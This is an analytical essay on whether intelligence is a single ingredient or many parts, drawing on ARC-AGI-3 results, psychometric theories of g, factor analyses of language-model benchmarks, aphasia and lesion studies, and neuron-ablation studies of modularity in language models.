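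All these results on the public games may also reflect training on those games, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out after the games did. ARC Prize's unpublished games are better evidence, but we have only the two Astra results on them and no test of VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World.

### How the predictions have fared

Of the capabilities proposed as missing, Chollet's has fared worst, and the evidence comes from his own test. ARC Prize had expected that models might eventually finish the games but would need many more actions than people. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Chollet could reply that his definition takes account of everything a system knew and practised beforehand, while the score counts only actions inside the game. Astra was trained on far more text than any person has read, and may have practised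 on similar puzzles. But this reply replaces the claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar games with the claim that they need enormous preparation first.

The results also count against the strongest form of LeCun's claim, since Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. But the games are a poor substitute for the physical world. They have a few thousand cells, one move at a time, and no randomness, whereas a robot carrying soup must handle a continuous stream of images and a sloshing liquid. The results therefore don't test LeCun's prediction about physical skill. ARC Prize also says that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

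Sutskever's claim is harder to test, because he expects models to do better on tests than in ordinary use. He thinks developers choose training tasks with the well-known tests in mind, so he can explain a high score as the result of preparation. Good performance on work that nobody prepared the model for would count against his claim. Han and colleagues provide a small example of such work by redrawing the games in three dimensions while keeping the same rules. The score fell from 99% to 84%, and the model needed 20,640 actions, more than the human baseline for the ordinary games. This looks like weak generalisation, but we don't know how well people would do on the redrawn games.

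These results hardly affect Patel's prediction. With the harnesses, notes and summaries work well within one game, better than the saxophone story might suggest. But in Rodionov's experiment nothing carried over from one game to the next. A person who had just played 24 of these games would probably start the 25th with better habits. Researchers could test continual learning by letting an agent play the games in sequence and checking whether it improves without getting worse at the earlier ones.

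Hassabis's claim has held up best of the five, though partly because he committed himself to less. Low scores that seemed to show one deficit turned out to involve memory as well as reasoning, which is easier to explain with several gaps than with one.

### Ten abilities and one zero

If today's systems lack several capabilities, it matters how much lacking just one would limit a system that had all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both range of abilities and level of skill. They take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of mental tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Physical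 skills don't count, so a system could get full marks without having any.

GPT-5 scored 57 points, up from GPT-4's 27, but the progress was very uneven. Reasoning rose from 0 points out of 10 to 7, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0. Memory storage is tested with tasks like remembering the name of someone you met yesterday or the ending of a draft you read yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, and warn that a system that scored 90 overall would still be badly impaired if it scored 0 on memory storage.

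They also think that developers hide this gap by relying on other abilities. For example, a model can keep an entire project in its working memory, but this requires a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that take weeks. By this standard, the summaries and notes that helped so much on ARC-AGI-3 are workarounds, and a high score there doesn't mean that the problem is solved. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, which would make the missing capability one more mechanism.

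A system can total 90 with a 0 for memory only because the scores are added. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* considers a family of averages that differ in how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, in which strong scores make up even less for weak ones.

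Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 1 on memory storage. Its developers have time to add nine points to one ability, which could raise memory storage from 1 to 10 or mathematics from 90 to 99.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 57.4 | 9.1 |
| Memory raised to 10 | 82.0 | 72.2 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics raised to 99 | 82.0 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

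Under the arithmetic mean, improving memory or mathematics raises the score by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, improving memory adds nearly 15 points, while improving mathematics adds about half a point. So even if intelligence has many parts, one missing part can matter a great deal, and someone like Patel could be right that a single capability is holding everything back.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing one. This gives about 51 for the system with nine scores of 90 and one of 1, 24 for GPT-5, and 7 for GPT-4. The GPT figures depend on how the calculation treats zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0, but the paper replaces each zero with a tiny positive number and reports 16. Replacing the zero with 1 out of 100 would give about 39. Nobody can measure memory accurately enough to justify one of these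 numbers over the others.

The weights are also debatable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests, as an illustration, giving reasoning 14% of the total and memory storage only 7%. Those weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64.

A more basic problem is that the geometric mean treats every ability on the list as necessary, so a brilliant lawyer who scored 0 for hearing because she was born deaf would get 0 overall. The arithmetic mean would take off at most ten points, which is closer to the truth. For memory storage, the geometric mean seems more appropriate, though that depends on the task. A model that forgets everything at the end of each conversation can still prove a theorem within one, but it would be much less useful as a colleague, because after a year in the job it would still need to be told where everything was.

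## Whether correlated test scores point to a single cause

Anyone who divides intelligence into ten abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, has to explain why those abilities tend to be correlated. People with large vocabularies are usually also above average at mental arithmetic and at spotting patterns in shapes. Many psychologists have taken this as evidence that all mental abilities have a single underlying cause. These correlations are even stronger among language models.

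### What Spearman found

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how clever schoolchildren seemed with how well they could tell apart similar musical notes, weights and levels of brightness. He used correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together. At a village school, he tested three senses in 24 children and collected three people's rankings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between the senses and the rankings were positive, averaging 0.38.

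Inaccurate measurement weakens a correlation, so Spearman tried to correct for it. The rankings of intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the tests of different senses at 0.25. He divided the correlation between the rankings and the sensory tests, 0.38, by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got about 1, which meant that the factor shared by the rankings was the same one shared by the sensory tests. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of targets. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the formula again gave about 1, as it should have, since they were aiming at the same targets. The method was sound, although 24 children are too few to make the result very precise.

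At a preparatory school, Spearman noticed a further pattern:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both musical abilities correlated most strongly with classics and most weakly with English and mathematics. We would expect roughly this pattern if every test depended on one factor, to different degrees. How strongly a test depends on the factor is now called its loading, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. Apart from measurement error, one musical ability's row in the table would then be an exact multiple of the other's.

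Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets considerably weaken the case for a single cause, since Minsky also believed in a group of functions. Even in Spearman's own data, one factor didn't explain everything, because two tests of Latin had something in common that two tests of French lacked.

### A summary or a cause

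The general factor, or g, is the statistical dimension that best summarises the positive correlations among different mental tests. It typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in scores between people, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

That percentage is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. If every pair of n tests correlates at r, the largest dimension explains (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. For ten tests that correlate at 0.4, this is 46%.

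One dimension can also explain a large share of the variance without being enough to describe the correlations. Suppose three tests of words and three of numbers correlate at 0.6 within each group and 0.3 between groups. The largest dimension explains 52% of the variance, but we still need a second one to describe the difference between words and numbers. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer made this objection in Cato Unbound (2007), writing that positive correlations "can require any number of dimensions to explain them" and that the correlations among real ability tests have never fitted just one.

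Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a summary of test scores, from psychological g, the supposed cause of those scores. Few people dispute the summary. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman thought g reflected "mental energy", and later researchers have suggested that it reflects the brain's speed or efficiency. But g could summarise the scores without causing them, just as a stock-market index summarises prices that tend to rise together without making them rise.

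### How many causes can look like one

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, realised by 1914 that Spearman's correlations didn't require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. He showed this with a model that produces such correlations without a general factor.

Suppose a mind has 10,000 small elements. People differ in how well each element works, and having one good element makes a person no more likely to have another. Each test uses a random selection of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of how well those elements work. Test A uses 36% of the elements, test B 49%, and test C 64%.

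By chance, A and B will have about 1,764 elements in common, which is 36% of 49% of 10,000. The two scores correlate only because of these shared elements. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each test uses, which is 1,764/√(3,600 × 4,900), or 0.42. In general, if tests i and j use shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the elements, the expected correlation is √(pᵢpⱼ). For A and C this is 0.48, and for B and C it is 0.56.

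A single factor with loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would produce the same three correlations. That isn't very impressive yet, because one factor can fit most sets of three positive correlations. So let's add test D, which uses 25% of the elements. Its correlations with A, B and C are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If there is only one factor, we should be able to split the four tests into two pairs in any way, multiply the two correlations, and always get the same answer:

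- A with B, and C with D: 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168
- A with C, and B with D: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- A with D, and B with C: 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168

A psychologist would find a perfect general factor in these scores, even though they come from a mind made of 10,000 independent elements. The statistician Cosma Shalizi therefore notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that we can't use correlations to determine whether Thomson's model or Spearman's is right. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary later worked out how to fit Thomson's model to real scores. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), they conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the brain in radically different ways.

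Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. This is partly right. In the example, the correlation between test A and the total of all 10,000 elements is 0.6, exactly the test's loading on the general factor. So in Thomson's model, g measures how good a person's elements are on the whole. But this total isn't an ingredient that anyone could add to a mind, just as a football team's average skill isn't something you could add to the team.

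Thomson didn't believe that minds really draw elements at random, and neither does Shalizi. More realistic theories have followed.

#### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities correlate because they help one another develop, a theory known as mutualism. A child with a good memory learns more words, which makes it easier to read, and she then learns facts that help her reason. Their equation for the growth of ability i is:

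dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. The first term slows growth near that limit. The second adds the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. When growth stops, each ability has reached Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ, its own limit plus the help it gets.

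For example, suppose memory and vocabulary affect each other, with M equal to 0.5 in both directions. A child whose limits are both 6 ends up with 12 in each. Another child, with a limit of 12 for memory and 6 for vocabulary, ends up with 20 in memory and 16 in vocabulary, so her better memory has raised her vocabulary too. If the two limits varied equally and independently across a large group of children, the finished abilities would correlate at 0.8 without any common cause.

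Unlike Thomson's model, this one predicts how people change. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested it in 2017 on people aged 14 to 25. They found that those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. However, commercial brain training mostly improves performance on the tasks people practise, which is some evidence against a theory in which abilities help each other. A few weeks of training may be too short to test an effect that is supposed to develop over a whole childhood.

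#### Processes that many tests use

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. They think every test uses several processes. Some are specific to words, numbers or shapes, and others are more general, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Far more tests use the general processes than the specific ones, so the overlap between tests isn't random.

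The general processes can also be a bottleneck. Suppose a boy knows his multiplication tables well enough to get the arithmetic right 90% of the time, but loses track of the intermediate results in half the problems. If both steps have to go right, and they fail independently, he solves 45% of the problems. Perfect arithmetic would raise that only to 50%. He will also lose track when rotating shapes in his head, so he will score low on both tests even if he is good at arithmetic and shapes.

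Of the alternatives, Kovacs and Conway's theory comes closest to a single ingredient, because a few processes limit performance on almost every test. But the theory includes several of these general processes, and a person could be good at one and bad at another.

### The case for a causal g

Those who think g is a cause point out that it is very stable. In *g: Artifact or Reality?*, Jensen (1986) reports that general factors from different sets of tests correlate highly, as long as the sets are large and varied. Krakauer cites a correlation above 0.95. If g were an artifact of the choice of tests, different tests should produce a different g.

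This shows that g doesn't depend on the particular tests chosen, but it doesn't show that g has a single cause. Averaging alone can produce such agreement. If 60 tests all correlate at 0.4 for any reason, and we split them into two sets of 30, the average scores on the two sets will correlate at 0.95. In Thomson's model, two large sets of tests agree because each uses nearly all the elements.

Another argument for a single cause is that g predicts health and success at work and in education. That makes g useful, but the combined effect of many mechanisms could predict them too. Evidence of a general factor in mice is more interesting, because it can't be due to reading or schooling. But different mouse tests might still depend on some of the same processes.

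The best reply from defenders of g is about the burden of proof. Thomson's elements have no names, and it is easy to match a pattern with 10,000 things that nobody has observed. One reader of Shalizi, writing in *g, a Statistical Myth*, makes a similar complaint. He would be more persuaded by a theory that fits the data, is at least somewhat credible as an account of thinking, and contains nothing like g. Mutualism and process overlap partly meet these conditions. Defenders of g can add that a single basic cause, such as differences in how quickly nerve cells signal, would explain why scores on such dissimilar tests correlate.

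Correlated test scores may turn out to have a single cause, but that would support the single-ingredient view less than it seems to. In a batch of laptops, those with faster processors will be better at editing video, sorting spreadsheets and playing chess. Speed is the single cause of that correlation, but each job still needs its own program, and a faster processor can't make up for a missing one.

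An ingredient that everyone has to the same degree could also be essential to human intelligence and have no effect on g. Every laptop in the batch needs memory to work, but if they all have the same amount, memory explains none of the differences among them. Studies of g are about why people differ, whereas the question of ingredients is mostly about what they have in common.

### Language models as test-takers

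Researchers can also run this analysis on language models, using scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, instead of people's scores on mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was an early example, covering 591 models. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and larger models tended to score higher on the general factor.

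Later studies have found similar results. Krakauer used major models' scores on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both took scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creativity in six domains.

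| Study | Models or versions | Tests | Largest dimension (% of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |

The methods differ slightly, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, but all of them are higher than is usual for people. Taken at face value, they are better evidence for one general ability in language models than psychologists have ever had for one in humans.

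A single factor in models' test scores may not reflect a single cause. Ilić and Gignac point out that a benchmark can have thousands of questions, while people get tired, so a model's scores contain less random error than a person's. They also think their benchmarks were too similar. They refused to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because that should show up in tests of spatial ability as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its single factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

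If developers choose training tasks with the well-known tests in mind, as Sutskever thinks they do, that will also raise scores on many benchmarks together. Most models learn from much the same internet text. A developer who collects more of that text and uses more computing power to train on it will improve a model's knowledge of history and chemistry together, whether or not the two depend on the same mechanism.

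*AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor remains after allowing for models' ability to reason about new problems. If so, different sets of tests may have different dominant factors.

#### Release dates and children's ages

Recent language models are better than early ones at nearly everything, and this alone will make almost any two benchmarks correlate. In the same way, if you test children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones will be much better at algebra, but only because they tend to be older.

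In one group of Spearman's pupils, the more intelligent children seemed to be worse at telling musical notes apart, until he allowed for age and the correlation became positive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* has a similar problem. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

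One way to deal with this is to estimate how well a typical model of each date would do, and analyse only how far each model is above or below that. When Krakauer did this, the share of the largest dimension fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's larger sample, by a different calculation, it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The second fall is very uncertain, because the statistical margin runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

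So release dates explain some of the general factor but probably not all of it. Zhu also warns that adjusting for release date removes real progress. If newer models score higher because their general ability improved, the adjustment removes that improvement too.

Size is another likely cause. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 open models and found a strong general factor that rose reliably with the number of weights in the model. Many of the models were variants of a few base models, so there were far fewer than 4,000 independent cases, though the researchers tried to allow for this. The finding fits the view that scale is enough, since one change improves scores on many tests. But size is a resource, and a larger model might use it to develop more mechanisms or better ones. The analysis also cannot test whether predicting text is the right learning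 principle, since nearly all the models learn that way.

### Did the general factor break up?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI peaked and then weakened. On four benchmarks, the largest dimension explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure fell to 80% for models released in the next six months, and to 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Krakauer thinks this may be because some models were specializing in long chains of reasoning. He suggests that language models are becoming "a society of minds", a phrase that recalls Minsky's work.

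But the 92% comes from eight models, the 80% from seven, and the 64% from four. Replacing one of those four could change the 64% a lot, and Krakauer acknowledges that such a small group can't confirm a second factor. Models from the same few months also differ less from one another, so quirks and errors account for more of the differences. When he added the models one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the largest dimension never explained less than 90%, and it finished at 93%.

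He also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, the subtraction alone produces an average of about −0.25. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in his general factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by lower scores on others. The pairs that stayed positive might be meaningful. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

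Larger analyses give some support to a weaker version of his claim. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the largest dimension explained only about half the variance, much as it does in human test scores. A second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at acting on a computer from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models at the computer-use extreme were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

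Zhu tested how well you can predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the rest. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this only to 81%, and even that gain disappeared with one common family of statistical methods.

Nobody has settled how many factors there are. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), found eight in the scores of 60. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count, and partly on who takes the tests. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and models on the same scale. Some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, as the ARC puzzles used to be, so no single order of difficulty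 fits both groups, and the index uses four dimensions.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores in the contingent world would correlate because each developer's budget affects all of its model's abilities, even though there is no general ability behind them.

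Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that act, and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if improving one ability improved them all. But developers might spend this money and still find that the training helps with other tasks.

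Changing something about a model and seeing which scores change is more informative than looking at correlations between scores. Hardy and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. After adjusting for general ability, models trained to follow instructions did much better on a test of following instructions, and worse on a test of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. A single ability that rises or falls as a whole can't explain scores moving in opposite directions. But different people built these models in different ways, so something other than the instruction training may explain the result. A cleaner experiment would start with one model, train copies of it on different skills, and test every copy on all of those skills.

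## Whether brains and language models divide into separate parts

Studying damage can help us judge whether two abilities depend on the same mechanism, which correlations among test scores can't settle. If an injury ruins one ability and spares another, the two probably don't depend on all the same mechanisms. Neurologists have studied injured brains in this way since the nineteenth century, and researchers can now do something similar with a language model by disabling some of its neurons.

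### Two patients with opposite problems

In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from deep inside both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could repeat a short string of digits about as well as anyone, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. In the late 1960s the psychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied a man known as K.F., whose brain injury had the opposite effect. K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits, but he learned and remembered lists of words normally.

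Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, because each patient lost an ability that the other kept. K.F.'s case makes it unlikely that a single memory system does both jobs and that forming lasting memories is simply harder, because he could form lasting memories but failed at the supposedly easier job. Molaison's case alone would fit that explanation, since any serious damage to a single system would affect the harder job first, just as a weak heart stops you running before it stops you walking.

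Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two separate mechanisms. Shallice and David Plaut trained a neural network to pronounce written words by way of their meanings, and then damaged it. Damage to one group of connections impaired abstract words more, and severe damage to a second group impaired concrete words more. Yet every word used both groups, so neither kind of word had its own part of the network. Concrete words relied more on the second group than abstract words did. In 1995 Plaut added that equally severe damage to the network could have quite different effects by chance. Psychologists who publish their most striking cases may therefore report patients with opposite impairments even where no separate mechanisms exist.

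### Thinking without language

Brain scans suggest that people have specialised networks for several kinds of thinking. The language network, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher described areas that respond when people think about someone else's beliefs. In 2016 Kanwisher, Jason Fischer and colleagues found other areas that respond when people predict how objects will behave, such as which way a tower of blocks will fall.

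Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not whether the task needs them, so researchers also study people with brain injuries. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* combines both kinds of evidence. In healthy people, the language network responded even when they judged whether the event in a drawing was plausible. (A jester entertaining a king is more plausible than a king entertaining a jester.) The researchers then tested two people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension. Large strokes had badly damaged their language networks, and neither could name a single picture aloud, but they judged the drawings nearly as well as healthy people did.

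Other abilities can survive aphasia too. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported that three men with severe aphasia had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* describes people with Broca's aphasia, who speak in short, broken phrases. When researchers showed these patients pictures and asked what the people in the pictures might be thinking, the patients understood the questions and gave sensible answers in very simple language.

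*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* objects that such patients have mainly lost grammar. They can still match words to pictures, as the two people with global aphasia could, so they may have enough inner speech to reason with. Patients who can't match even simple words to pictures do badly on reasoning tests. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes related work by Juliana Baldo and her colleagues, in which people with aphasia had particular trouble with puzzles that required reasoning about relations, not just matching patterns.

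However, a stroke large enough to destroy someone's vocabulary often damages neighbouring areas too, and that damage could be what impairs their reasoning. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an earlier study of 17 people with global aphasia, who fell into three groups. One group had almost normal abilities apart from language, another had trouble with attention and recognition, and the third was severely impaired overall. The degree of impairment didn't depend on how well the patients understood speech, though a later study of people with milder aphasia did find a link between the severity of the aphasia and problems with attention and memory.

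The patients with almost normal abilities are hard to explain if reasoning always requires language. But these patients had learned to speak long before their injuries, so people might still need language to learn to reason.

### A network for many kinds of difficulty

Some brain areas respond to almost any difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, it includes parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and becomes active when people hold something in mind, stop themselves from responding, or switch their attention, among other things. Duncan thinks the network divides a complicated task into steps and assembles what each step requires. If so, it does part of the choosing that Minsky left largely unexplained.

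Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and their colleagues studied how brain injuries affect fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* summarises the research as showing that frontal injuries lower scores on tests of this ability, particularly if they involve the multiple-demand network. In 2018 Woolgar's group measured how much of the damage in 80 patients lay in that network and how much in the language network. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, but damage to the language network didn't. The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency, which psychologists test by asking people to list as many words of a given kind as they can in a short time. This double dissociation comes from a group of patients, so it doesn't depend on a few striking cases.

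Other results fit Duncan's network less well. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which you choose the shape that completes a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did badly, and they did worse if the damage was on the right. Since the network includes parietal areas, we would expect parietal damage to lower scores too.

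The frontal lobes also do more than support fluid intelligence. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal lobe damage did worse than healthy people at verbal fluency and at naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, even after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) note in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts poor performance on several standard tests of mental control, but not on a more lifelike task.

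The multiple-demand network is still the best candidate in the brain for a single ingredient, because so many tasks use it and damage to it lowers scores on tests closely tied to g. It could help explain why test scores correlate, much as Kovacs and Conway proposed. But the brain needs specialised systems as well as a shared one. For example, the two people with global aphasia couldn't say what was in a drawing, even though they could tell whether it made sense.

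### Finding the neurons a task depends on

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for similar divisions in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks: eight on language, twenty on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning, and nine on social reasoning. They matched each domain to a network in the human brain, pairing formal reasoning with the multiple-demand network.

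A neuron in a language model is a simple unit that outputs a number, and even the smallest of the six models has about 1.3 million of them. Testing each neuron separately would take too long, so Han and colleagues estimated their importance by attribution patching:

1. Write two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129.
2. Run the model on both and record how active each neuron is.
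3. Calculate how much a small increase in each neuron's activity would strengthen the model's preference for the answer to the original problem.
4. Multiply this effect by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two problems.

A neuron's score is (z − z′) · g, where z and z′ are its activity on the original and alternative problems, and g is the effect, per unit, of a small increase in activity on the preference for the right answer. If a neuron's activity is 5 on the original and 2 on the alternative, and each extra unit adds 0.1 to that preference, its score is 3 · 0.1 = 0.3. A neuron scores zero if it detects the difference between the problems but has no influence on the answer. The score is an estimate because the method assumes that the effect of a change in activity is proportional to its size.

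Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each list contains 1,311 neurons, the averages were 11.1% and 3.2%, or about 262 shared neurons for two tasks in the same domain and about 81 for two tasks in different domains. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

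They then ablated, or disabled, the neurons listed for one task while the model worked on a different task. To do this, they set each neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the new problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they didn't.

| Source of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
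|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain comparisons. If every domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning isn't statistically significant.

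In one demonstration, researchers asked a model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model gave the right physics in bad grammar when they disabled its language neurons, and the wrong physics in good grammar when they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons. Because this double dissociation occurred within one model, it can't be due to differences between individuals, as it might be with Molaison and K.F.

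Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which might explain the overlap. To check, Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. It did well on the language tasks but got both versions of a reasoning problem right only 3 to 9% of the time, depending on the domain. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its language tasks still stood apart from the others, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly, so similar wording isn't enough to produce the pattern.

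The comparison doesn't show that having separate parts makes a model better at reasoning. Attribution patching has no reasoning to locate in a model that can't tell two problems apart. A better test would follow one model through training and check whether the parts appear before or after the abilities. Researchers could try this with OLMo 2, one of the six models, because its developers have published versions from intermediate stages of training.

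### How separate are the parts?

The separation is clearest among the few most important neurons.

| Share of neurons listed for each task | Overlap within a domain (%) | Overlap across domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, which explains some of the change. But when Han and colleagues disabled the top 5% of neurons for a domain in one model, accuracy fell by 43 points on tasks in that domain and by about 17 points on tasks from other domains. The models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons and many others that serve several purposes.

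The division is far from complete even among the top 0.1% of neurons. Two tasks in the same domain typically share fewer than a quarter of these neurons. In the smallest model, two tasks in different domains share about 81, where chance would produce only a handful.

The size of the losses also depends on how the researchers disable the neurons. Their main method gives the neurons values that push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a stroke only destroys tissue. When they instead set the neurons to zero in one model, the largest loss within a domain fell from 32.9 points to 8.5. Losses were still larger within domains than across them.

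More seriously, attribution patching can miss general-purpose mechanisms. A neuron that keeps the model following its instructions may be equally active for 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. Its score would then be zero, however important it is.

Han and colleagues also left out attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared the attention heads that a version of GPT-2 used for two seemingly different tasks. One was to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something, and the other was to name the colour of an object in a list. About 78% of the heads were the same.

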